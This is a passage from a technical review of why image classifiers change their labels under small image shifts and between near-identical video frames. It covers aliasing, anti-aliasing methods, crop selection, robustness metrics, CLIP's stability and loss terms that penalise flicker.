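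More blurring doesn't solve this. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) works through the case of a smooth wave. If every second value is kept from a wave 16 pixels long, far above the four-pixel limit, the eight remaining values sum to zero. The same is true for a copy shifted by one pixel. After a ReLU, the paper's formulas give sums of 2.41 and 2.61, a difference of about 8%. For a wave of 32 pixels, the difference is about 2%. The sums differ because the ReLU creates a sharp corner where the wave crosses zero, and the remaining grid is too coarse to represent it.

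If each layer adds some distortion, deeper layers should be less stable. Azulay and Weiss tested this by training extra classification layers on the intermediate outputs of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels computed from early layers, and the rate rose with depth. Labels from early layers are probably less accurate and have narrower margins, which would make them change more often, so this is fairly good evidence that the instability builds up inside the network.

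### Patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers, such as DINOv2, do little repeated subsampling, but their first step subsamples heavily. They cut the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a vector. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that this amounts to a convolution that keeps one position in 16 in each direction. A one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels out of every patch and into the next, so all the vectors change.

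A shift of exactly 16 pixels moves whole patches, but it still changes the vectors in most vision transformers because they add a code for each patch's absolute position. Later layers mix the patches by attention, in which each patch takes a weighted average of all the others. The weights come from a softmax over similarity scores, a nonlinear step that doesn't preserve shifts of a fraction of a patch. In Shifman and Weiss's plots, DINOv2's share for the correct class rises and falls repeatedly as the window slides. They attribute this to the patches.

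This does not make transformers less stable than convolutional networks in practice. In the one-pixel tests described earlier, the transformer DINOv2 changed its label less often than the convolutional ResNet-50. The transformer design makes instability possible, but training affects how much remains.

### What networks learn from shifted photographs

Engineers normally train classifiers on random crops of each photograph, a form of data augmentation. A dog in a photograph therefore appears at many positions with the same label, which should teach the network to ignore small shifts.

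Azulay and Weiss distinguish two kinds of invariance that a classifier might learn from shifted training photographs. A fully invariant classifier gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns similar to those in its training set. Partial invariance is enough for a perfect training score, because training rewards only correct labels on the shifted training photographs.

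This matters more because training photographs lack variety. Photographers centre their subjects and choose how much of the frame to fill. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures are centred close-ups of the face. A network can learn from such pictures to tolerate shifts of a large, central terrier without learning to tolerate shifts of a small one in the corner. This would explain why one-pixel shifts hardly ever changed the label on typical photographs but often did on unusual ones.

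Two experiments with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel pictures in ten classes, support partial invariance. Azulay and Weiss trained one network on pictures shrunk and moved around a black background, and another on enlarged crops. Each became steadier mainly at the sizes it had trained on. Chaman and Dokmanić trained a ResNet-18 on randomly shifted pictures, then turned the test pictures upside down. The network gave a picture and its shifted copy the same label 97.8% of the time for upright pictures and 84.9% for upside-down ones.

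Narrow margins could explain some of this without partial invariance. Accuracy on the upside-down pictures was only 45%, so the network presumably had low confidence in most of its answers, and low-confidence answers change more easily. But Azulay and Weiss found that a photograph's similarity to the training set predicted instability better than another network's confidence did, which is partial evidence that narrow margins aren't the whole explanation. Confidence still had some predictive power, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

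Subsampling and partial invariance are compatible explanations. Subsampling removes the guarantee of stability that the design would otherwise provide, and training restores stability only for familiar kinds of image. Azulay and Weiss checked this by training a small CIFAR-10 network with no subsampling. Its output was perfectly stable under shifts, even for pictures shrunk to sizes it had never trained on, and its accuracy was about 80%, similar to a version with subsampling. Doing this for large images takes too much computation, so researchers have looked for remedies that need less.

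### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added the missing blur to standard networks. Max-pooling, for example, is a common layer that takes the largest value in each small window and usually moves the window two positions at a time. With windows of two, it turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row shifts by one position, the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang computes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and only then discards every second value. The output is then 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one, and the two have the same sum.

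With a blur five positions wide, ResNet-50 gave two randomly shifted versions of an ImageNet photograph the same label 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%, which removed about a fifth of the disagreements. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring discards information. ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, gave matching labels 89.8% of the time without the blur, so adding the blur improved stability more than doubling the depth did.

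Most of the instability remained. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels for small pictures on a black background, and up to 20% for the least typical crops. The nonlinear layers are one likely cause. Another is that Zhang left the first subsampling step in ResNet unblurred, to avoid computing it at full resolution.

A network could in principle learn to blur for itself, but Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) note in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* that ResNet-50's shortcut connections can't, because they subsample right after a filter one pixel wide, which can't mix neighbouring values. Adding a fixed blur to these connections alone raised accuracy from 76.5% to about 77.1%. Blurring every convolutional layer lowered it to between 61.5% and 74.2%, depending on the blur. These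 results show that aliasing and too much blur both harm recognition, but they don't measure stability.

### Exact invariance to wrap-around shifts

Chaman and Dokmanić designed a subsampling method, adaptive polyphase sampling, to handle image shifts. A network that keeps every second row and column can start from any of four positions, each giving a different grid. A standard network always uses the same one. A one-pixel shift moves the image's values from one grid to another, but the set of four grids stays the same, up to a shift. Adaptive polyphase sampling keeps the grid with the largest sum of squares, so it selects the same values from the original and the shifted image, and a ReLU treats them identically.

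On ImageNet, this raised a ResNet-18's consistency from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The guarantee holds even before training. But invariance alone does not make a network useful. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives the example of a network that is perfectly invariant because it always outputs zero.

The guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts that wrap around. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) extended it to fractional shifts with the AFC, the network from the earlier shift tests. The AFC replaces the usual nonlinear function with a quadratic, *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*². A quadratic can at most double the highest frequency in a feature map, whereas a ReLU creates arbitrarily high ones. The network moves each map to a finer grid, applies the quadratic, removes the detail the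 original grid can't represent, and returns to that grid.

Michaeli and Soudry later built an alias-free transformer. They kept a standard nonlinear function because a quadratic one reduced accuracy too much, so the model's invariance to shifts is only approximate. They compared three versions of XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers, under wrap-around shifts.

| Version | Accuracy | Same label, whole-pixel shifts | Same label, half-pixel shifts | Training time |
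|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version nearly eliminates the problem with almost no loss of accuracy, but it takes seven times as long to train.

Realistic shifts change what is visible at the edges of the picture, so the guarantees no longer apply. Chaman and Dokmanić explain that each layer spreads these differences further inwards. On CIFAR-10, with randomly placed crops and standard padding, their ResNet-18 was 95.1% consistent, compared with 90.8% for the standard network.

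In Shifman and Weiss's test, a random realistic shift of one pixel changed the AFC's label 0.95% of the time, compared with 3.9% for ConvNeXt-T, the standard network on which the AFC is based. Removing aliasing therefore seems to prevent about three quarters of these changes, though the AFC also differs from ConvNeXt-T in other ways and was less accurate on the same photographs (74.9% against 78.3%). For 2.7% of images, at least one of the one-pixel shifts still changed the AFC's label.

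### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss propose Robust Inference by Crop Selection, a method that works on realistic shifts and needs no retraining. It computes a score for every possible square crop of a given size from the crop's pixels, then passes the classifier only the highest-scoring crop that also scores higher than its eight neighbours. After a small shift, most of the crops in the new image are exact copies of crops in the old one, so the same crop is usually selected again.

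The score doesn't have to relate to the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed grid of random numbers, adds up the results and takes the remainder after division. Another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to large blobs. Either works as long as identical crops always get identical scores.

The guarantee comes from counting. An image *n* pixels wide has *n* − *k* + 1 positions along each side for a crop of width *k*. Suppose an adversary may shift the image by up to Δ pixels in any direction. Across all the shifted versions there are *n* − *k* + 1 + 2Δ positions per side, and *n* − *k* + 1 − 2Δ of them are present in every version. If the highest-scoring crop is one of the shared ones, every version selects it and the adversary fails. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, then

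P(adversary succeeds) ≤ 1 − ((*n* − *k* + 1 − 2Δ)/(*n* − *k* + 1 + 2Δ))².

With 140-pixel crops from a 224-pixel image and one-pixel shifts, the fraction is 83/87, so the output is certain to stay the same for at least 91% of images. The true figure should be higher, because a classifier often gives two different crops the same label. The next table shows results on 1,000 photographs with the Mexican hat filter.

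| Model | Accuracy | Same label, worst one-pixel shift | Same nearest photograph, worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 98.8% | 95.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with crop selection | 78.9% | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 89.8% | 59.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T with crop selection | 72.9% | 97.9% | 94.3% |

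Shifman and Weiss describe the drop in accuracy as about 1%. DINOv2 lost 1.7 points with this filter and about 1.5 with the random one, but the two ConvNeXt networks lost around five points. A 140-pixel crop contains only 39% of the image, and this evidently affects DINOv2 less. Larger crops would be more accurate but weaken the guarantee. For 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel image, the formula gives only 78%.

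The guarantee also weakens quickly for larger shifts. At nine pixels it falls to 42%, while in measurements DINOv2 kept its label under the worst shift on 89.5% of images with crop selection and 84.2% without it.

The theorem's main assumption fails on real video because sensor noise changes nearly every pixel from frame to frame, so a crop and its shifted copy no longer have identical scores. If two distant crops have similar scores, noise could switch the selection from one to the other, giving the classifier a very different picture. The random filter seems especially vulnerable because taking a remainder can turn a tiny change in the sum into a large change in the score. Shifman and Weiss tested only whole-pixel shifts of still photographs, so their results don't show whether crop selection would reduce flicker on video or make it worse.

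### Pose, blur and light

The theory of subsampling is about translation, but it extends to some changes of pose. Azulay and Weiss prove that the sum over a shiftable map also stays the same when different parts of the image move by different amounts, as long as everything that affects a given detector moves together. When an otter lifts its head, an ear detector that covers only the head meets this condition. Detectors in deep layers often won't meet it, because they cover much of the picture, including the body and the water behind it. Azulay and Weiss show a video in which a very small change in an otter's posture makes the score of the correct class collapse. Aliasing may contribute to that, but the theory doesn't predict how much.

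Zhang measured ResNet-50's flip probabilities on ImageNet-P, the edited photograph sequences, with and without the five-position anti-aliasing blur. The results give a rough idea of how much the blur helps with other kinds of change.

| Change | Standard | With blur | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 4.9% | 3.8% | −22% |
| Rotation | 6.8% | 5.7% | −17% |
| Scale | 11.3% | 9.5% | −17% |
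| Tilt | 4.0% | 3.4% | −14% |
| Zoom blur | 4.3% | 3.7% | −13% |
| Shot noise | 17.4% | 15.2% | −12% |
| Snow | 7.5% | 6.8% | −10% |
| Motion blur | 6.0% | 5.4% | −9% |
| Brightness | 3.0% | 3.2% | +4% |

The benefit is largest for shifts and other geometric changes, as the theory predicts. It is about half as large for motion blur and absent for brightness changes, which don't move the image. Since Zhang's blur removes only part of the aliasing, these reductions probably understate how much aliasing contributes to flicker under geometric changes. They still suggest that removing all aliasing would leave much of the flicker in real video, particularly where the light varies. Comparisons across many models can address the separate question of whether networks that are steady under shifts are also steady on video.

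If training teaches a network to ignore shifts only on familiar images, the same is probably true of blur, pose and lighting, and video contains many unfamiliar combinations of them. This would also explain why fine-tuning on about 300 frames per video left ResNet-50's accuracy gap at 15 points on new videos. The network may have become steady only on clips like those it trained on. But an explanation this broad is hard to disprove, and it doesn't predict the size of the gap. Comparing flicker on the training clips with flicker on new ones, at equal margins, would test it directly.

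## What predicts stability across many models

Networks that are steady under small shifts also tend to be steady on video. Among the 24 models that Gu and colleagues compared, the correlation between the two was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Edited photographs might therefore substitute for video in stability tests. However, the correlation could come from anything else that varies between models, most obviously accuracy. When Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and corrected for accuracy, some of the strongest correlations became weak.

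### What a correlation can show

Gu and colleagues applied ten kinds of edit to their images, each at five strengths. They measured how often each model stayed right after an edit, and compared this with how often it stayed right on neighbouring video frames.

| Edit | Correlation with stability on video |
|---|---|
| Small shift | 0.97 |
| Saturation | 0.96 |
| Hue | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 0.93 |
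| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 |
| Shot noise | 0.59 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 |

They recommend shifts and colour edits as substitutes for video when suitable footage is hard to get. Someone choosing between ready-made networks can use these substitutes without knowing why they work. They are much weaker evidence about how to make a network steadier, because some other property could explain both a network's score on the edited images and its score on video.

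Accuracy is probably such a property. More accurate models were more stable on video, under shifts and under colour edits, but accuracy had little relation to stability under noise or pixelation. So the edits under which stability best predicts stability on video are also the ones under which it correlates with accuracy. Using conditional accuracy doesn't remove the problem because, as Taori and colleagues point out, a more accurate model is more likely than a less accurate one to get the neighbouring frame right, even when both were right on the anchor frame.

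The correlation of 0.97 between shift scores and video scores could be much lower among equally accurate models. If both scores had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, it would fall to about 0.7. If both had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy, it would fall to about 0.24. Gu and colleagues don't report this calculation.

The 24 models also fall into two groups, twelve trained from scratch and twelve pretrained on ImageNet, and the pretrained ones were all more accurate. If two scores both improve with pretraining, they will be correlated across all 24 models even if they are unrelated within each group. With group averages four within-group standard deviations apart on both scores, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.8.

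The best check is to change one property and see whether the other changes too. Taori and colleagues had a network trained on images with altered saturation. When the saturation changed, it lost only 1% of its accuracy, while an ordinary network lost 12%. On video, it lost 18% and the ordinary network lost 19%. So making a network robust to saturation changes barely reduced flicker, despite the correlation of 0.96.

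Shifts have not had the same check, because Taori and colleagues' set of edits doesn't include them. Sensitivity to shifts could still cause flicker, since objects in video move and subsampling makes networks sensitive to movement. Gu and colleagues found slight evidence of this sensitivity. Their models handled shifts of 1 and 16 pixels equally well, but did slightly better with shifts of exactly 4 and 8 pixels, which the researchers attributed to the convolutional design.

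Gu and colleagues also found that the more accurate designs were steadier under shifts, whereas Azulay and Weiss had reported that modern networks were less steady. The results probably differ because Gu and colleagues moved a crop within a full-sized picture, while Azulay and Weiss's comparison used small pictures on a larger background, which are less familiar to the networks.

### Effective and relative robustness

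Suppose model A is right on 80% of an ordinary test set and 75% of a harder one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is better on both sets, but it loses 14 points and A loses only 5. To compare them fairly, one needs to know what score on the harder set is normal for a model of each accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate this from networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way. They call the resulting baseline β and define the effective robustness of a model *f* as

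ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary set and acc₂ is accuracy on the harder one. If 68% is normal for models like A and 80% for models like B, then A's effective robustness is +7 points and B's is −4.

A training method can raise this number while making the model worse on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, which compares a modified model *f*′ with the original *f*:

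τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*).

If A is a modified version of B, its relative robustness is 75 − 76, or −1 point. The modification made accuracy fall less between the two sets, but B is still the better model to use. A method is worth using only if both numbers are positive.

The baseline is a straight line on the logit scale, which replaces each accuracy *a* with ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). On this scale, going from 50% to 60% is the same size step as going from 90% to about 93%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best straight-line fits. The choice of scale makes little difference in the middle of the range but a large one near 100%.

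### From photographs to anchors, and from anchors to the worst frame

A network trained on photographs can fail on video because the footage is unfamiliar or because its answers change between similar frames. Taori and colleagues measured these effects separately. They measured the effect of unfamiliar footage, which they call dataset shift, by comparing accuracy on ImageNet photographs with accuracy on anchor frames. They measured the effect of flicker, which they call consistency shift, by comparing accuracy on anchor frames with pm-10 accuracy.

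Accuracy on photographs predicted accuracy on anchors well. The baseline accounted for 95% of the variation between standard networks on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 83% on YTBB-Robust. Few special training methods beat it consistently. On the YouTube anchors, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3 points, but such gains didn't carry over to the other dataset shifts.

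Anchor accuracy also predicts pm-10 accuracy closely. Part of this relationship comes from the scoring, because a clip that passes at pm-10 nearly always has a correct anchor too, so it counts towards both accuracies. The close fit is therefore less impressive than it would be between accuracies on two separate sets of images.

Most training methods gave no effective robustness to the change from anchors to worst frames. The main exception was adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. These networks scored above the baseline by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, but they were less accurate overall. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, so an ordinary ResNet-50 classified more ImageNet-Vid-Robust clips without a mistake.

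One other network, Noisy Student, combined high accuracy with a substantial gain. It is a large network trained on 300 million extra images by self-training, in which one network labels images for another to learn from. Its effective robustness was 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust. It differs from standard networks in data, size and training method, so this result doesn't show which of the three helped.

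Taori and colleagues also correlated effective robustness to artificial edits with effective robustness on video, leaving out the standard networks.

| Artificial test | Photographs to anchors, ImageNet-Vid | Photographs to anchors, YouTube | Anchors to worst frame, ImageNet-Vid | Anchors to worst frame, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks (average) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
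| JPEG compression | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Saturation | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Brightness | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Contrast | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.61 | −0.50 |

This order is almost the reverse of Gu and colleagues'. JPEG compression was near the bottom of their list and is near the top here, while saturation drops from 0.96 in their list to 0.38 or less here. Taori and colleagues attribute the difference to accuracy and to the human review of their frames. The choice of models must also matter, since Gu and colleagues trained all of theirs in the same basic way.

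The high correlation with adversarial attacks comes largely from the adversarially trained networks, which do well on both tests. These networks may also explain the negative correlation for contrast, because Taori and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks worse at handling low-contrast images. Since one unusual group can produce strong correlations in either direction, the negative correlation doesn't mean that training on contrast changes would make flicker worse.

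### Adversarial robustness at a distance

Adversarial training's benefit is surprising, because the changes between video frames are far larger than the ones it prepares a network for. Gu and colleagues found that only 1.6% of frame pairs 66 milliseconds apart differed by no more than 16 per pixel value, the usual adversarial limit, and almost none of the pairs with flicker did. They concluded that adversarial robustness doesn't directly measure robustness on video.

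Both results can be true because a perfect defence guarantees the label only within the limit of 16, while training a network to withstand small changes alters how it responds to images in general. If it learns to rely less on faint, fine detail, it will probably also be less sensitive to many larger changes it wasn't trained on. The strong correlations with noise and JPEG compression, which mostly disturb fine detail, fit this explanation.

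The usual distance also makes video frames seem further apart than they are by other measures, since it records only the largest pixel change. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Changing all of them by 16 gives the same total squared change as a change of 213, the average distance between frames, in only one of every 177 values. Real frames differ in many more pixels than that, so they are still further apart than adversarial pairs, but the ratio of 213 to 16 exaggerates how much further.

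The benefit may be overstated. Adversarially trained networks have low anchor accuracy, so the baseline compares them with older and smaller networks such as AlexNet. A modern design might have done somewhat better than those networks even without adversarial training.

### CLIP on the video tests

Shankar and colleagues also tested the largest CLIP model, a vision transformer. They used it zero-shot, giving it the names of the video classes but not training it on them. The table compares it with ResNet-50 and Noisy Student. The last column gives the error rate at pm-10 divided by the error rate on the anchors alone.

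| Network | Anchor accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Gap in points | Share of correct anchors lost | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet-Vid-Robust** | | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 22% | 1.5 |
| Noisy Student | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 | 7% | 1.5 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 95.3% | 89.2% | 6.1 | 6% | 2.3 |
| **YTBB-Robust** | | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 | 23% | 1.3 |
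| Noisy Student | 67.7% | 63.5% | 4.2 | 6% | 1.1 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 95.2% | 88.5% | 6.7 | 7% | 2.4 |

CLIP has one of the smallest gaps among the accurate models in Shankar and colleagues' comparison, though Noisy Student's is slightly smaller. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, CLIP's error rate rises by 6.1 percentage points, from 4.7% to 10.8%, while ResNet-50's rises by 15 points, from 32.5% to 47.5%. CLIP therefore looks much steadier than ResNet-50 when measured by the gap, but much less steady when measured by the relative increase in error, since its error rate more than doubles while ResNet-50's rises by about half.

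For flicker, the share of correct anchors lost is the best of these comparisons. It is the chance that a model that is currently right will make a mistake within a third of a second, which is what a user would want to know. That chance is about one in fifteen for CLIP and more than one in five for ResNet-50. The ratio of error rates penalises accurate models. If two models each lose 6% of their correct anchors, a model with 50% accuracy goes from 50% errors to 53%, while a model with 99% accuracy goes from 1% to about 7%.

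The ratio shows what share of a model's failures are flicker. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, CLIP makes at least one mistake in 10.8% of clips, and in more than half of those it is right on the anchor frame. For ResNet-50, the share is about a third. CLIP, the better model, therefore has less flicker overall, though flicker accounts for more of its failures.

It is harder to tell whether CLIP is steadier than its accuracy predicts. Shankar and colleagues publish scores for 32 ordinary ImageNet networks on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. A straight line fitted to these scores on the logit scale predicts a pm-10 accuracy of about 90% for a model with CLIP's anchor accuracy, so CLIP's actual 89.2% would be unremarkable. A straight line fitted to the untransformed percentages predicts about 80%, which would make CLIP nine points better than expected. On YTBB-Robust, the corresponding predictions are about 94%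 and 85%, and CLIP's 88.5% falls between them.

No ordinary network comes close to CLIP's accuracy. The best is right on 78% of the ImageNet-Vid anchors and 65% of the YouTube ones, so each line has to extend far beyond the data. CLIP flickers less than these networks, but the published scores can't show whether this is due to some special stability or just its higher accuracy.

### Scale, data or class names

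Much of CLIP's advantage is in its accuracy on single frames, before flicker is measured. Zero-shot CLIP is right on 76% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as ResNet-50, but on the ImageNet-Vid anchor frames it is 28 points ahead. The main thing to explain is therefore its accuracy on unfamiliar footage.

Some of the advantage comes from the class names. Zero-shot CLIP can use "person" as a class, whereas an ordinary ImageNet network has only three narrow classes of person. A version of CLIP with a final layer trained on ImageNet is also limited to ImageNet's classes, and its results are clearly worse. Its accuracy falls from 89.1% to 77.2% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 68.7% to 63.1% on YTBB-Robust.

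These two versions differ in training as well as class names, but the names are the more likely cause, because the extra training made no significant difference to accuracy on the video sets when both versions used ImageNet's class list. The names account for about 70% of CLIP's lead over ResNet-50 in anchor accuracy on YTBB-Robust. They matter less for stability on that set, where the version with ImageNet classes lost 8% of its correct anchors, compared with 7% for zero-shot CLIP and 23% for ResNet-50. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust the same three models lost 13%, 6% and 22%, so there the names account for close to half of the improvement over ResNet-50, and the rest must come from something else about CLIP.

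In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its variety, learning from captions, the use of text prompts at test time, and the training objective. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness.

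In the reverse experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million web images without their captions, then fine-tuned it with class labels taken from simple word matches in the captions. The network matched the performance of CLIP training on the same images. They concluded that the variety of the training images is the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that captions help only indirectly, by making it practical to train on such varied images.

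The amount of training data seems to matter less. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same, at least on ImageNetV2. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites similar evidence that a larger training set doesn't necessarily help, and that filtering the data may help more. According to *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), CLIP remained strongly robust in an experiment that removed training images like those in the tests, so such images alone don't seem to explain its robustness.

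*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) found that the wording of prompts had no effect on effective robustness. Scrambling the word order of the training captions lowered accuracy but left models on the same effective robustness line. This doesn't contradict the result about class names, because rewording a prompt keeps the same class, whereas the video tests replaced three odd kinds of person with "person".

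Fang and colleagues tested models on sketches, artworks, objects in odd positions and new collections of photographs, which are all dataset shifts. Their results therefore give a good explanation of why CLIP does well on unfamiliar footage. But none of their experiments used video, so they don't show that varied data reduces flicker between similar frames.

Results on edited photographs are a reason to doubt it. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested CLIP on ImageNet-P, the edited photograph sequences. CLIP's version of ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 114%, worse than AlexNet, while the standard ResNet-50 had 53%. In the sequences that slide sideways by a pixel per frame, these rates mean that CLIP's label changed at about 11% of steps and the standard network's at under 5%. Larger CLIP networks of the same family did better, and the largest had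 a rate of 77%.

The two sets of results are compatible. ImageNet-P uses all 1,000 narrow classes, so a change from one breed of dog to another counts as a flip, and zero-shot CLIP has not been trained on ImageNet's class boundaries. The video tests use about 30 broad classes that are easy to tell apart. The CLIP networks tested on ImageNet-P were also convolutional, whereas the one tested on video was a large transformer. CLIP's stability on video may therefore depend a good deal on how broad the classes are.

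There are no published pm-10 scores for later encoders such as DINOv2 to help separate these factors. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who edited photographs and measured how far apart the embeddings of the edited versions were. As that spread grew, average accuracy fell roughly in a straight line. Measuring the spread doesn't require labels, so if the same relation holds between video frames, engineers could use it to estimate how often a model will flicker on their own footage. Nobody seems to have tried this.

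### From flicker to a failure of generalisation

Researchers usually study flicker because they think it reveals what a classifier has really learned. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. In an accepted pair of frames, a person sees the same object, and nothing relevant to its label has changed.
2. A classifier that had learned what a bear looks like would therefore give both frames the same label.
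3. Actual classifiers are often right on one frame and wrong on the other.
4. An unfamiliar bear or an odd angle can't explain the error, because the classifier was right about the same bear from the same angle a moment earlier.
5. So its correct answers depend partly on details that have nothing to do with bears, and its accuracy on separate photographs overstates what it has learned.

The evidence for flicker is strong, and human review supports the claim that the frames look alike, although less firmly for frames that are further apart. The weak point is inferring from a correct anchor that the classifier can reliably recognise the object. A classifier that is unsure about an odd view may be right on some frames and wrong on others, and if the anchor is one it got right, the clip counts towards the gap.

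On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ResNet-50 is right on 67.5% of anchors, but its pm-10 accuracy is 52.5%. A classifier would get about the same scores if it were always right on 52.5% of clips, always wrong on 17.5%, and guessed afresh on every frame of the other 30%, with an even chance of being right. It would be right on half of the anchors in those uncertain clips, but would almost never be right on every frame of one. The gap is therefore compatible with a classifier that has learned most of what it needs and is unsure about 30% of clips.

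Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the flicker, though. A classifier always gives the same image the same scores, so its answer changes only when the image does, and the changes between these frames are details a person would ignore. An uncertain classifier could also give the same wrong answer throughout a clip. Flicker therefore shows that irrelevant details decide some answers, but not that they play a large part in the answers the classifier gives with confidence.

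A common objection is that scoring the worst of twenty frames would lower any imperfect model's score. This is a good reason not to read the gap as an error rate, but it is a weaker objection to the argument about generalisation, because the worst-case score only finds errors the model already makes. ResNet-50 loses 22% of its correct anchors, which implies an error rate of at least about 1.2% on nearby frames, even though these look the same as the ones it got right.

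The near-straight line between anchor accuracy and pm-10 accuracy strengthens the objection. Ordinary networks of equal accuracy mostly flicker by similar amounts, whereas a separate defect would probably affect some much more than others. Part of this regularity is built into the score, but it still suggests that flicker and ordinary errors are largely the same weakness, and that a network that recognises more objects correctly will usually flicker less.

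Distribution shift can't fully explain flicker, even though most of these networks learned from photographs rather than video. Flicker persists after training on video, as it did when fine-tuning left ResNet-50's gap on ImageNet-Vid-Robust at 15 points. The training and test videos came from the same collection, so the remaining flicker is an ordinary failure to generalise from one set of videos to a similar one.

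But persistence on one dataset doesn't show that unfamiliarity is unimportant. On the YouTube frames, ResNet-50 lost 23% of its correct anchors before fine-tuning and 10% after. A test video can also be unfamiliar even if it comes from the same source as the training videos, because 4,000 clips contain a limited range of animals, backgrounds and lighting. Too little variety in training and poor generalisation may be two descriptions of the same fact, but they suggest different remedies. More varied data should fix the first, while the second might require a different way of training.

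## Training methods meant to reduce flicker

The obvious way to reduce flicker is to penalise a network when its output changes between two similar images. A network that gives every image the same answer would avoid this penalty, so training also has to reward correct answers. The results depend on how the two are weighted.

A network that is rarely right has few correct answers to lose, so its accuracy gap can shrink without its answers becoming steadier. The share of correct anchors lost and pm-10 accuracy are better ways to judge a training method's results.

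### How much weight to give stability

Dutson and colleagues worked out how large the penalty can safely be. For a clip of τ frames, let *p*ₜ be the output on frame *t*, *y*ₜ the correct output, and δ a distance between outputs. Apart from the corruptions they add to the frames, their loss is

Σₜ δ(*p*ₜ, *y*ₜ) + λ Σₜ δ(*p*ₜ, *p*ₜ₊₁).

The first sum measures error, the second measures change from frame to frame, and λ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy. If λ is below 1/2, the correct outputs have the lowest possible loss. If λ is above τ − 1, repeating the first output for the whole clip gives the lowest loss, even if the scene changes.

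An example with labels shows where these limits come from. Let δ be 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ. Suppose a cat walks in front of a dog, so the correct label is "dog", then "cat" for *m* frames, then "dog" again. Following the change adds 2λ to the loss, because the label changes twice, and ignoring it adds *m*, one for each wrong frame. The loss is therefore lower if the model ignores any such change that lasts fewer than 2λ frames. If λ is below 1/2, no change is that short. If λ is 5, the model gets a lower loss by ignoring a cat that is in view for fewer than ten frames, or about a third of a second. If the cat stays until the end of the clip, following the change adds only λ and ignoring it adds at most τ − 1, which gives the upper limit.

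The lower limit also helps a model that makes mistakes. Correcting one wrong label lowers the loss by 1 and adds at most two label changes, which raise it by at most 2λ, so with λ below 1/2 a correction always reduces the loss.

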